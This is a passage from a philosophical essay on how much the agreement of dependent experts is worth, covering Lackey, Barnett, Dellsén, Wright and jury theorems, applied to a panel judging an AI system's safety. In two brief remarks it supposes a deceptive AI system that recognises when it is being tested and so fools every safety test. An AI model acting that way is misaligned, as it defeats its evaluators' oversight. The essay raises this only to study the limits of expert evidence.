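Philosophers who hold different views on most questions about disagreement have accepted something like Goldman's principle. Adam Elga, who thinks people should generally move towards the views of those who disagree with them, said that an additional opinion should sway us only to the extent that it is independent of those we have already counted, and called this "completely uncontroversial". Thomas Kelly, who thinks people may often keep their own view, agreed that the number of people who share an opinion means little unless they reached it independently.

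In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued that they were wrong. She distinguishes autonomous from non-autonomous dependence on another person. Someone who depends autonomously on a source assesses how reliable it is, watches for reasons to doubt it, and compares what it says with what they already believe. Someone who depends non-autonomously accepts whatever the source says, as a very young child does with its parents.

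Alves and Posselt adapt one of Lackey's cases. A man with coeliac disease falls ill after eating a pizza, and two food analysts test the leftovers. Catarina finds traces of gluten and Daniel finds none. A third analyst, Abigail, wasn't there, but she listens to both, knows Catarina's work and believes her. Abigail's belief rests entirely on what Catarina told her, but Lackey would still say that it gives the man more reason to think the pizza contained gluten.

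One reason Abigail's agreement can add evidence is that she knows about food analysis, so she would have noticed if Catarina had described an implausible result. She may also have good evidence of Catarina's competence, which would be useful if Catarina began to doubt herself. If Abigail states flatly that there was gluten, she also takes responsibility for the claim. This seems to be the weakest evidence, since people often vouch for claims that turn out to be wrong. It helps only if the risk of embarrassment made her check more carefully.

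Lackey agrees that Abigail's opinion adds nothing if she believes everything Catarina says, but denies that we need a principle about dependence to explain why. Lackey argues that someone who forms beliefs this way isn't thinking rationally, so she isn't the equal of the other two analysts and hardly counts as an expert. Lackey concludes that whenever the people involved are epistemic peers, even a wholly dependent opinion can add support.

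### Could we have predicted the agreement?

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett tries to save the principle by redefining "dependent". He imagines that you are cheating in a logic exam and can see the answers of three classmates, Anna, Beth and Chad, who are about equally good at logic. Beth and Chad have answered that a certain proposition is true, and Anna that it is false. With nothing else to go on, you should copy Beth and Chad. But if you saw Chad copy from Beth without thinking, you have one answer on each side and no reason to prefer either.

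Lackey would say that if Chad blindly copies Beth's answer, he isn't her peer. Barnett replies that this is true only if peers must be equally rational. On this question, Chad is bound to be exactly as accurate as Beth, so they are accuracy peers, and something else must explain why his answer adds no evidence.

According to Barnett, one expert's opinion depends completely on another's if, before learning either opinion, you could be certain what the first expert would think given what the second thought. When two such opinions agree, they provide only as much evidence as the second expert's opinion alone, because you could have predicted the first from it.

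This account also handles the cases Lackey used against the principle. Suppose Chad checks each answer he steals from Beth. If you know he never changes one, you can still predict his answer, so his agreement adds no evidence. But suppose he catches half of Beth's mistakes and never changes a correct answer. Beth is right five times in six, so she typically gets 10 of 12 questions right. Chad agrees with those 10 answers and with 1 of the 2 wrong ones. When they agree, they are right 10 times in 11, or about 91 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Beth alone.

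Instead of checking Beth's answer, Chad might check whether she is good at logic and copy her only if she is. If you don't know what he found, you learn from his copying that he thinks well of her, and you should trust her answer more. If you already know, his copying adds no evidence. Suppose he approves of Beth but falls ill and misses the exam. His good opinion of her is just as useful to you as if he had copied her answer. So Barnett can agree with Lackey that careful reliance often adds support and still hold that predictable agreement doesn't.

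An opinion that you can't fully predict from another expert's adds evidence only if the unpredictable part is related to the truth. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. You can't be sure what he will write, and he will still be right about 72 percent of the time. But once you know Beth's answer, you learn only about the die from his. He is as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, so he is a non-discriminating reflector in Goldman's sense.

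An expert can even be the most reliable member of a group and add no evidence. If a fourth student asks Anna, Beth and Chad for their answers and adopts the most popular one, she may well be right more often than any of them, but anyone who has already seen their three answers could have worked out hers.

These cases give very different values to the same two matching answers:

| How Chad's answer is related to Beth's | Probability that the shared answer is right |
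|---|---|
| He copies it | 0.83 |
| He copies it unless the die shows a six | 0.83 |
| He copies it but catches half her mistakes | 0.91 |
| He works alone and is as accurate as she is | 0.96 |
| He is as accurate as she is but never makes the same mistake | 1 |

In the bottom row, Chad and Beth aren't independent. They might have complementary strengths, so that at least one of them is right on every question. They then agree less often than two independent students would, but when they do agree, you can be certain of the answer. Perfect complements are rare, but Barnett thinks milder cases occur in real life. If so, an expert from a different background, who tends to make different mistakes, may add more evidence than a separate expert of the same kind.

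### One method, millions of users

Chad copied from Beth, so her opinion caused his. Barnett gives another example to show that opinions can depend on each other even when neither caused the other. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge it by how the chicken struts. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. A chicken walks by. Dawn says it is female, and the millions all say it is male. You can't use either method yourself. How confident should you be that the chicken is male?

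Barnett's answer is one half. Since nobody misapplied a method, one of the methods must be wrong about this chicken. Out of 1,000 chickens, each method gets 100 wrong. Both methods may get some of the same chickens wrong, but excluding those leaves each method with the same number of errors. If both get the same 10 wrong, then only the head method is wrong about 90 chickens, and only the strut method is wrong about another 90. This chicken is in one of those two groups, and you have no reason to think it is in one rather than the other.

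Each of the millions could have discovered the strut method on a different farm, without hearing that anyone else used it. They aren't careless or irrational either, so Lackey can't deny that they are Dawn's peers. Their opinions count as one because, once you know what one of them thinks, you know what the rest think. Without Dawn, you should have been 90 percent confident that the chicken was male after hearing from one of them, and still 90 percent confident after hearing from them all.

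One objection is that Dawn and the millions aren't peers, because she has evidence for one method and they have evidence for the other. Barnett replies that we can suppose they all know both methods and happened to use different ones this time.

In practice, people sometimes misapply methods, so having more people helps a little. Suppose each person misreads the chicken 5 percent of the time. A single verdict is then right only 86 percent of the time, but the mistakes of millions of people cancel out, so their majority is still right 90 percent of the time. If the two methods go wrong independently, your credence that the chicken is male should be about 0.59. Adding people reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the method they share. If all forty panellists based their verdicts on the same set of safety tests, their agreement would be good evidence that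 they had read the results correctly, but much weaker evidence that passing those tests makes a system safe.

### Do experts who think for themselves agree more reliably?

If copying makes agreement less valuable, perhaps experts should try not to influence one another. Dellsén defends a version of this view in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. An expert is autonomous about a claim to the extent that other experts' acceptance of it doesn't directly influence whether she accepts it. She may still learn from their data and arguments, as long as she evaluates these herself.

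One objection is that ignoring what competent colleagues think seems irrational. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that if I trust myself because I am careful and able, then to be consistent I must also trust other people who are equally careful and able. Dellsén answers by separating what an expert believes from what she accepts in her role as an expert. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion may be asked to set aside the first diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and tests suggest to her. She can still give the first diagnosis as much weight as it deserves in what she privately believes.

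Dellsén also offers a proof that, other things being equal, a claim is more likely to be true when the experts who agree on it are more autonomous. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that the proof fails. The proof compares two groups whose members are individually equally likely to accept the claim. It treats less autonomous experts as more probabilistically dependent on one another, so they all agree more often. It then assumes that the two groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true, so the dependent group's extra agreements must all be on falsehoods.

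An example with 100 hypotheses, half of them true, shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the autonomous experts agree on 40 hypotheses and the dependent experts on 50. If each group agrees on 35 true ones, the autonomous group is right in 35 of 40 cases, or 87.5 percent, and the dependent group in 35 of 50, or 70 percent. If instead each group agrees on 5 false ones, the autonomous group is still right 87.5 percent of the time, but the dependent group is right in 45 of 50 cases, or 90 percent. Wright points out that we can't tell from the idea of dependence which assumption to make.

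Dellsén replied to Wright that he meant to compare groups that had already agreed. That doesn't seem to meet the objection. Even after a group has agreed, how far we should trust its agreement depends on how likely it was to agree if the claim was true, compared with if the claim was false. The disputed assumption determines that comparison.

Dependence can even make a group more reliable. Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out some, but not all, of the alternatives to a hypothesis. If they explain their reasoning to each other, they may be able to rule out the rest and correctly agree. Both still think for themselves even though Jill's opinion now affects the probability of Iris's, so experts can be autonomous without being probabilistically independent.

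Wright thinks autonomy is valuable because it lets experts check a claim against what they each know. If Iris accepts the hypothesis just because Jill does, nobody uses what Iris knows and Jill doesn't, and an error that only Iris could have spotted goes unnoticed. Groups that examine a claim from more relevant points of view are less likely to accept it by mistake. Wright calls this mechanism critical triangulation. Ten identical experts who each decided alone would gain little from it, since they would in effect check the same evidence ten times. On a question about long-term unemployment, Wright would expect fewer mistaken agreements from a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist than from three macroeconomists at the US Federal Reserve.

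This argument supports less than Dellsén wanted. A more varied and autonomous group will agree on fewer falsehoods, but probably also on fewer truths. Its agreement is a better sign of truth only if false agreements fall by a larger proportion than true ones. Wright thinks this is plausible if the extra points of view come from real experts, but it depends on an assumption about how people reason and isn't mathematically guaranteed.

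Official committees can easily lose the benefit of independent opinions. Norway and Sweden often appoint expert committees to help prepare legislation, and because a united report carries more weight, members may feel pressure to agree. A body that wanted to know how much evidence the agreement of forty experts provides could ask each of them for a written opinion before they met.

### What to ask about an agreeing expert

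The viewer wants to know how much more likely Carla was to agree with Ben if he was right than if he was wrong. The viewer can't observe this, but she can ask what Carla looked at. Carla may have run new tests, read the results of Ben's tests, or read only his conclusion. If Carla used his results, it matters whether she could have found out if the tests were faulty. If she used only his conclusion, it matters whether she knows his work well enough to judge him, and whether she would have said so if she had thought him careless.

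Past mistakes are especially informative. Suppose Ben got 20 earlier questions wrong, and Carla gave the same wrong answer to 18 of them. If she also agreed with 95 percent of his correct answers, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06. If she had given the same wrong answer to only 6 of the 20, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.3, or about 3.2. The panellists may have such a record for earlier AI systems.

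The answer can differ from one of Carla's opinions to the next. Barnett imagines that Beth writes down how confident she is in each answer. Chad copies her when she is 90 percent confident, her maximum, and otherwise solves the problem himself. His agreement therefore adds evidence only on the questions she finds harder. Similarly, an expert may work carefully through disputed questions herself but repeat the standard view on anything her colleagues regard as settled, so knowing that she is generally an independent thinker isn't enough.

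If an argument persuaded the agreeing expert, it matters how easily she is persuaded. In another of Barnett's cases, Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing, while Anna has an argument for the opposite conclusion but hasn't tried it on anyone. If Beth is so charismatic that Chad would have accepted a bad argument from her too, his agreement adds little, and the evidence for the two conclusions is about equal. If he would probably have rejected a bad one, the evidence favors Beth's conclusion. Similarly, Ana's lack of supporters on the panel counts against her argument only to the extent that the other members have read it and would have changed their minds if it were good.

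## How much does a large majority prove?

If Carla works alone and is as accurate as Ben, her agreement triples the odds that the system is safe. Thirty-eight more experts like her would seem to leave no doubt. Philosophers who think that numbers matter in a disagreement often support this reasoning with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is about a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a version with two premises, competence and independence. Competence means that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. Independence means that whether some voters are right makes no difference to the probability that others are. If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows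 and approaches 1.

Suppose each voter is right 60 percent of the time. The majority is then right about 65 percent of the time in a group of three, 90 percent in a group of 41, and 98 percent in a group of 101. In a large enough group, the majority is almost certain to be right even if each voter does only slightly better than guessing. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51 percent of the time, their majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

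We can think of each vote as a coin toss that comes up correct 60 percent of the time. Over many tosses, the share that come up correct settles close to 60 percent, so it almost never drops below half.

It is less obvious why a small increase in size always helps. Two people who join a group with an odd number of members can change the result only if the majority was ahead by a single vote and they both vote against it. Out of 1,000 such narrow majorities, 600 are right, and the newcomers overturn 96 of these by both being wrong. The other 400 are wrong, and the newcomers correct 144 of these by both being right, so the larger group is right more often.

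If voters are worse than chance, a majority is even less reliable than a single voter. When each of 41 voters is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 10 percent of the time. Unequal competence can also make a majority less reliable than its best member. If an expert who is right 90 percent of the time decides by majority vote with two independent colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time, the group will be right only 79 percent of the time, because the colleagues sometimes outvote her when she is right.

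The theorem also assumes that people vote for what they believe, but they may have reason not to, even if they all want the right result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight have split evenly, in which case four competent colleagues think he is innocent. That makes his guilt less likely than she had thought, so she votes to acquit. If everyone reasoned like this, the jury would unanimously acquit a defendant they all believed guilty.

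### Before the vote and after it

The jury theorem is about the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. The viewer already knows how the panel voted and wants to know how confident that should make her. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) treats these as separate questions.

Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, recounts an example from Kelly that shows how widely the probability that a majority is right can vary. Fifty people, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, split 30 to 20 on a question with two possible answers. Kelly puts the probability that the thirty are right at more than 98 percent. Before the vote, the probability that a majority would be right was only about 90 percent. If the vote had been 26 to 24, the probability that the twenty-six were right would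 have been 69 percent.

We can get Kelly's figure from Bayes' rule by assuming that the two answers were equally likely at the start. Each "yes" vote is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as probable if "yes" is the right answer, so it multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.5. Each "no" vote divides them by 1.5. The twenty "no" votes cancel twenty of the thirty "yes" votes, and the ten left over give odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. For voters who are each right with probability p:

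new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(votes for − votes against)

If all the jurors are equally reliable and independent, how likely a majority is to be right depends only on its lead in votes, not on the proportion or the size of the group. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The divided jury's verdict is more likely to be right, because its majority leads by 14 votes and the unanimous jury's leads by only 12, though most people would probably trust the unanimous jury more.

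Condorcet's formula left out the odds a person gave "yes" before the vote, and List added them. They can matter a great deal. Someone who started with odds of 99 to 1 against "yes" should be only 37 percent confident of it after Kelly's 30-to-20 vote.

Some rules require a special majority, such as 10 jurors out of 12. List argues that if the purpose of such a rule is to be sure enough of the answer, and Condorcet's assumptions hold, it should require a fixed lead in votes rather than a fixed proportion. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds, consults experts who are each right 60 percent of the time, and wants odds of at least 100 to 1. She needs a lead of 12 votes. A vote of 12 to 0 would give her that lead, but so would 506 to 494. Hardly anyone would call the second result the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence demands.

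The rule about differences also depends on experts being equally good at recognising both answers. The expert imagined earlier called nine in ten safe systems "safe", but also three in ten of the unsafe ones. Her "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by 3, but her "unsafe" divides them by 7, because she says "unsafe" about seven in ten unsafe systems and only one in ten safe ones. If fifty experts like her voted 30 to 20 for "safe", the odds would be almost 400 to 1 that the system was *unsafe*. Only about five of them should call a safe system "unsafe", so twenty such votes are much more likely if the system is unsafe.

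### Forty to one

If Kelly's assumptions hold for the panel, the majority's lead of 39 votes multiplies the odds of safety by 1.5^39, or about 7.4 million. A viewer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against safety would end with odds of about 7,000 to 1 in favour. Those odds already count the dissenter's vote, which cancels one of the forty others, so her argument would need a likelihood ratio of about 7,000 to bring the viewer to even odds.

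The vote itself is a reason to doubt this calculation. If 41 independent experts are each right 60 percent of the time, about 25 of them should be right. At least 40 would be right only about once in 44 million votes. So it is much more likely that the experts are right more than 60 percent of the time, or that they aren't independent.

Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, object to List's result with an example of two juries. One convicts by 10 to 0 and the other by 56 to 44. Condorcet's formula favours the larger jury, because its margin is 12 votes rather than 10. But the close vote suggests that the jurors found the case hard, while the unanimous vote suggests that they found it easy and so may be more reliable. Romeijn and Atkinson therefore assume only that jurors do better than chance, and treat the vote as evidence about the jurors'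 reliability as well as about the defendant.

In their model, the 10-to-0 vote supports a credence in guilt of about 0.9995, while the 56-to-44 vote supports only about 0.88. Kelly's 30-to-20 vote supports about 0.92 instead of 0.98. That seems closer to common sense. For the panel, however, the odds of safety are even more extreme than before, about 100 billion to 1, because a 40-to-1 vote is evidence that the experts are very reliable. Uncertainty about how good the experts are therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with the calculation. The remaining possible explanation is the assumption that their judgments are independent.

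### Many readers of the same evidence

Suppose the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. The jurors hear about the hair and convict. A larger jury wouldn't help, because the extra jurors would hear about the same hair.

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) propose an alternative to Condorcet's model of voting. In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect receives a separate clue about the truth. Dietrich and List instead have all the jurors interpret the same body of evidence, and the truth affects the votes only through that evidence. The evidence is misleading if even an ideal interpreter, who always draws the best conclusion from it, would get the wrong answer. Dietrich and List assume that each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with the ideal interpreter, and that the jurors' errors of interpretation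 are independent of one another.

Suppose the evidence about the panel's system misleads with probability 0.2, whether the system is safe or not, and each expert reads the evidence correctly with probability 0.9. The probabilities of a 40-to-1 vote for "safe" are then:

if the system is safe: 41 × (0.8 × 0.9^40 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1^40 × 0.9)

if it is unsafe: 41 × (0.2 × 0.9^40 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1^40 × 0.9)

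The last term in each line covers the possibility that forty experts misread the evidence in the same direction, and it is small enough to ignore. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so a viewer who started with even odds should have a credence of 0.8 that the system is safe.

The vote makes it practically certain that the evidence points to safety, but evidence that points to safety is right only four times in five. More experts can only make the viewer surer of what the evidence points to, and a few are enough for that:

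| Vote for and against "safe" | Credence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 0.740 |
| 2 to 0 | 0.793 |
| 3 to 0 | 0.799 |
| 40 to 1 | 0.800 |
| 4,000 to 100 | 0.800 |

Someone who knew only that each expert was right 74 percent of the time, and who assumed that the experts' judgments were independent, would have calculated odds of about 5 × 10^17 to 1 instead of 4 to 1 from the same 40-to-1 vote.

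Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is short of certainty. In most earlier models of dependent voters, such as those where people follow an opinion leader, the probability that the majority is right still approached certainty, but more slowly than with independent voters.

The 0.2 figure is invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If the evidence misleads one time in a hundred, the forty verdicts support a credence of 0.99, and if it misleads four times in ten, they support only 0.6. The viewer therefore needs to know how reliable the safety tests are much more than how many people have read the results.

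Experts could exceed this ceiling if each produced new evidence, but that is harder than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient. Something unusual about the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable. Similarly, if the panel's system can recognise when someone is testing it, forty separately designed tests could all fail for that reason.

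In the model, everyone has the same evidence, so if forty people read it one way, the lone dissenter has almost certainly misread it. But if she has evidence of her own, the model no longer applies. Suppose her evidence is separate from theirs and just as likely to mislead, and she also reads it correctly with probability 0.9. Her verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, in favour of danger. Dividing 4 by 2.8 gives odds of safety of 1.4 to 1, or a credence of only 0.58. The forty would then outweigh her only slightly. Similarly, in Barnett's example, Dawn's single verdict on the chicken counted for as much as those of the millions who all used the other method.

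### How many independent experts are forty worth?

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent experts provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. This result applies most directly to experts who estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of dangerous requests that a system will refuse. The correlation between the errors in two experts' estimates, written ρ (rho), is 0 if the errors have no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

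As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, Clemen and Winkler find the number of independent experts who would leave a decision maker with the same remaining uncertainty as the dependent group. If all the estimates are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation, the average of n independent estimates has 1/n times the variance, or average squared error, of a single estimate. With correlation, it has (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that variance. The dependent group is therefore worth this many independent experts:

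effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Forty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another provide as much evidence as about 3.1 independent experts (40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3)). Adding more experts with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
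| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If each expert's estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of forty independent estimates would typically be wrong by 1.6 points. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by 5.6 points, and consulting a million experts would only reduce this to 5.5. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that an additional correlated expert contributes "usually very little". In this example, the forty-first expert adds the equivalent of 0.004 independent experts.

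For yes-or-no verdicts, the effective number is only a rough guide, but it can still show how much a correlation might matter to a dissenter. To balance forty independent experts who are each right 60 percent of the time, she could be wrong no more than about once in 11 million verdicts. If there were only 3.1 such experts, she would need to be right only about 78 percent of the time.

The guide is rough because the same correlation can arise in different ways, and the right credence depends on how it arose. In the shared-evidence example, the correlation between one expert's being right and another's is 0.53, and a 40-to-1 vote supports odds of 4 to 1 that the majority is right. Members of a different panel might also each be right 74 percent of the time, but secretly agree to give the same answer on 53 percent of questions and work independently on the rest. The correlation is again 0.53.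 But in a 40-to-1 vote on that panel, the single dissent shows that the members worked independently on this question, which raises the odds that the majority is right to about 5 × 10^17 to 1.

### Why competence and independence rarely hold together

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that defending the premises one at a time changes the question partway through. In such a defence, judges seem competent because they get most cases right, and they seem independent if they vote by secret ballot without discussing the case.

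Suppose an innocent defendant confesses in court to protect the real murderer. Given this particular case and everything that all the judges saw and heard, their votes may well be independent, because any remaining differences between their votes come from private factors, such as a bad night's sleep. But the judges aren't competent here, because the false confession will probably fool most of them.

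On a case picked at random from all criminal cases, however, the judges are competent, since false confessions are rare. But their votes aren't independent. When one judge gets a case wrong, the case is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to have got it wrong too. A secret ballot can't prevent this, because it can happen even if the judges don't influence one another. Dietrich points out that even a hot courtroom could make them all reason badly at once.

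An observer also cannot directly check whether the judges are competent in the case at hand. She would need to know whether the evidence was misleading, which would require knowing whether the defendant was guilty. The viewer has the same problem with the panel. She may reasonably believe that AI experts are usually right about AI, and this gives her a probability that they are right about this system. But it does not guarantee that each of them has a better than even chance of being right. If the system is one of the deceptive ones, most of them may be wrong together.

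### Large groups are fallible but better than small ones

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace both premises with weaker ones. Votes need to be independent only when the problem is held fixed, where "the problem" includes everything that influences more than one voter. Voters may do worse than chance on some problems, but they must beat chance by any given margin at least as often as they fall short of it by that margin. For example, problems on which each voter has a 70 percent chance of being right must be at least as common as problems on which each has a 30 percent chance.

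These premises imply that a larger group is still more likely to be right than a smaller one. But as the group grows, its reliability approaches the share of problems on which voters do better than chance, plus half the share on which they do exactly as well as chance.

They illustrate this with a government that asks economic advisers at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers never speak to one another, but they all read the same reports, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and rely on the same theories. Suppose 80 percent of such problems are easy and 20 percent are difficult, and each adviser is right 80 percent of the time on easy problems and 20 percent of the time on difficult ones. A single adviser is then right 68 percent of the time, the majority among three 74 percent, and the majority among eleven 79 percent. As the number of advisers grows,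 the majority's reliability approaches 80 percent, the share of problems that are easy, so hiring hundreds more would gain the government less than one percentage point.

A majority can become less reliable as the group grows, even if each voter is right more often than not on average. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, each voter is right 99 percent of the time on the easy half of the problems and 49 percent of the time on the difficult half, which averages 74 percent. On the difficult problems, the majority of a large group is almost always wrong, because each voter's slight tendency towards error adds up across the group. Across all the problems, the majority of 41 voters is right about 72 percent of the time, and the majority of 10,001 only about 51 percent. The revised theorem excludes this case because voters do slightly worse than chance on half the problems and never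 only slightly better.

Under the revised theorem, a government that wants better answers does better to turn difficult problems into easy ones than to ask more people, which would be enough if Condorcet's original theorem held. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that education and discussion can help. Although discussion makes votes more alike, which looks harmful in Condorcet's model, it can also give each voter facts and objections that only one of them had noticed. For the same reason, a regulator who wanted to know whether the panel's system was safe would probably learn more from one new kind of test than from forty more opinions about the old tests.

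### Questions with more than two answers

The panel had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", but experts may prefer a third answer, such as "too early to say". Condorcet's theorem doesn't directly cover choices among three answers. Jaksland imagines people who each have a 40 percent chance of choosing the right answer and a 30 percent chance of choosing each of two wrong ones. The right answer is the most popular, but these people are wrong 60 percent of the time, so the theorem seems to count against them if we lump the two wrong answers together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Goodin proved in 2001 that if people vote independently and each is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one, the probability that the right answer gets the most votes approaches 1 as the group grows.

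Some yes-or-no questions have one answer that is much more specific than the other. The encyclopedia's example is whether the global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, good climate scientists will probably fail to recognise this when the evidence is also compatible with a rise of 2.2 or 2.4 degrees. Nearly all of them will answer no to such questions, and they will nearly always be right, but in the rare cases where the answer is yes, the majority will be wrong.

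The same could happen if the dissenter predicts that the system will fail in one particular way. Suppose 80 percent of experts would reject such a prediction even if it were true, and 99 percent would reject it if it were false. Each rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.8, or only about 1.2, against the prediction. Forty independent rejections would still multiply the odds against it by about 5,000, but forty rejections based on the same first impression would not. And even if her prediction is wrong, the system may fail in another way.

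### How much dependence can a majority survive?

Some philosophers argue that they should suspend judgment on most philosophical questions because equally capable colleagues disagree with them on nearly every one. Kelly and Grundmann reply that someone in a clear majority may not have to. Jonathan Matheson and Brandon Carey answer that philosophers go to the same schools and study under the same teachers, so a majority among them is weaker evidence than it seems. Jaksland noticed that neither side had calculated how dependent on one another philosophers' opinions would have to be to make a majority useless as evidence.

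He uses a lower bound that Krishna Ladha published in 1992. The average share of voters who are right is p, and the majority goes wrong only if this share falls to one half or below. The less the share varies from one question to another, the less often that can happen. When all voters are equally competent and every pair is equally correlated, we can write the bound using the effective number of experts, N, from Clemen and Winkler's formula:

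reliability of the majority ≥ (p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + p(1 − p) / N)

Jaksland applies the bound to scientific realism, roughly the view that our best scientific theories are true or nearly true even about things we can't observe. In a survey of philosophers published in 2014, 699 of 931 respondents accepted this view or leaned towards it, as did 56 of the 94 specialists in the philosophy of science. He assumes that the shared evidence points to the right answer with probability 0.85, and that each philosopher reads it correctly with probability 0.785. A single philosopher then has about a 70 percent chance of being right, which he takes as the minimum for reasonable belief.

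If the philosophers depend on one another only through the shared evidence, the majority of either group is right almost exactly 85 percent of the time. If their readings of the evidence also have an average correlation of 0.1, the majority of the 931 still reads it correctly at least 83 percent of the time, compared with 78.5 percent for one philosopher, and is right overall at least 73 percent of the time. Above a correlation of about 0.13, the lower bound for reading the evidence correctly falls below a single philosopher's reliability. Above 0.15, the bound is never more than slightly higher than that reliability, however competent the philosophers are.

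These results are more favourable to majorities than they look, because the bound is calculated for the worst possible pattern of dependence. In the shared-evidence example, where the correlation is 0.53, the bound guarantees only that the majority among 41 experts is right at least 36 percent of the time. The majority is actually right 80 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a single expert. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a majority is worse than one of its members. Carey and Matheson are right that dependence can make it worse, but they would need to show that philosophers depend on one another in a harmful way, not just that they depend on one another.

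Jaksland's figures are also of limited use to the panel. They give the reliability of a majority before the vote, so they are the same whether scientific realism wins by one vote or by hundreds. And at a correlation of 0.3, the bound for 41 experts who each have a 78.5 percent chance of being right is only 60 percent, which is too low to be reassuring about superintelligence.

He found no published estimates of how competent philosophers are or how strongly their opinions are correlated. He thinks competence may be very hard to measure because philosophers have settled so few questions. But he thinks correlation would be relatively easy to measure, because someone could ask pairs of philosophers many questions and see how often they agree.

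That seems too hopeful, because competent people often agree even when they are independent. Suppose two philosophers agree on 70 percent of questions with two answers. If each is right 78.5 percent of the time, the correlation is about 0.11, and the majority of 931 such philosophers is right at least 81 percent of the time. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, the same rate of agreement means a correlation of about 0.38, and the bound guarantees only that the majority is right at least 10 percent of the time. To learn how much their agreement is worth, we would need some questions whose answers we already knew.

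## Does expert opinion still count once you have heard the argument?

In a jury theorem, Ana, the panel's lone dissenter, counts as one vote against forty. But she has also published an argument. Someone who has read and understood it may wonder why the vote should still matter, since the number of people who support an argument doesn't affect how good it is.

### How an argument can make its author irrelevant

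Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality who has long warned about superintelligence, defends this attitude by claiming that argument screens off authority. One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, learning the second should not change how likely you think a claim is. In his example, a garden sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time the sprinkler is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9 percent. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent whether or not it is night, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

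Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion belongs to a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have met those arguments:

truth → argument → expert's belief

When we know only what an expert believes, we can reason back along the chain and infer that a good argument probably exists. When we already know how good the argument is, her belief has nothing to add:

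P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

Suppose a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record each make a surprising claim about rocks. We should trust the geologist far more. But if both then give full and equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage. Arguments can therefore make credentials nearly irrelevant, but we still want to hear a well-qualified person's reasons.

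Hearing an expert's argument makes her opinion redundant as evidence only if the hearer can assess the argument fully and the expert's belief rests on it. If Ana has told us everything that persuaded her, a reader who can follow all of it may ignore her degrees. But the forty experts who disagree with her may have relied on test results, or on objections that she never mentions, and their verdicts are still evidence about those. The reader would have to hear and assess their reasons too before setting their verdicts aside.

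Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can eliminate authority completely. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions from thirty years of experience. He would therefore trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if he made it himself. However, he has found a small error in one of Jaynes's books by doing the algebra.

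We can calculate how much an expert's opinion should count for someone who can check an argument only imperfectly. Suppose Ana's case depends on one difficult step, and a reader starts with even odds that it is sound. The reader checks the step and finds nothing wrong. Then an expert says it is flawed. The expert is right about such steps nine times in ten, and the expert's mistakes are independent of the reader's.

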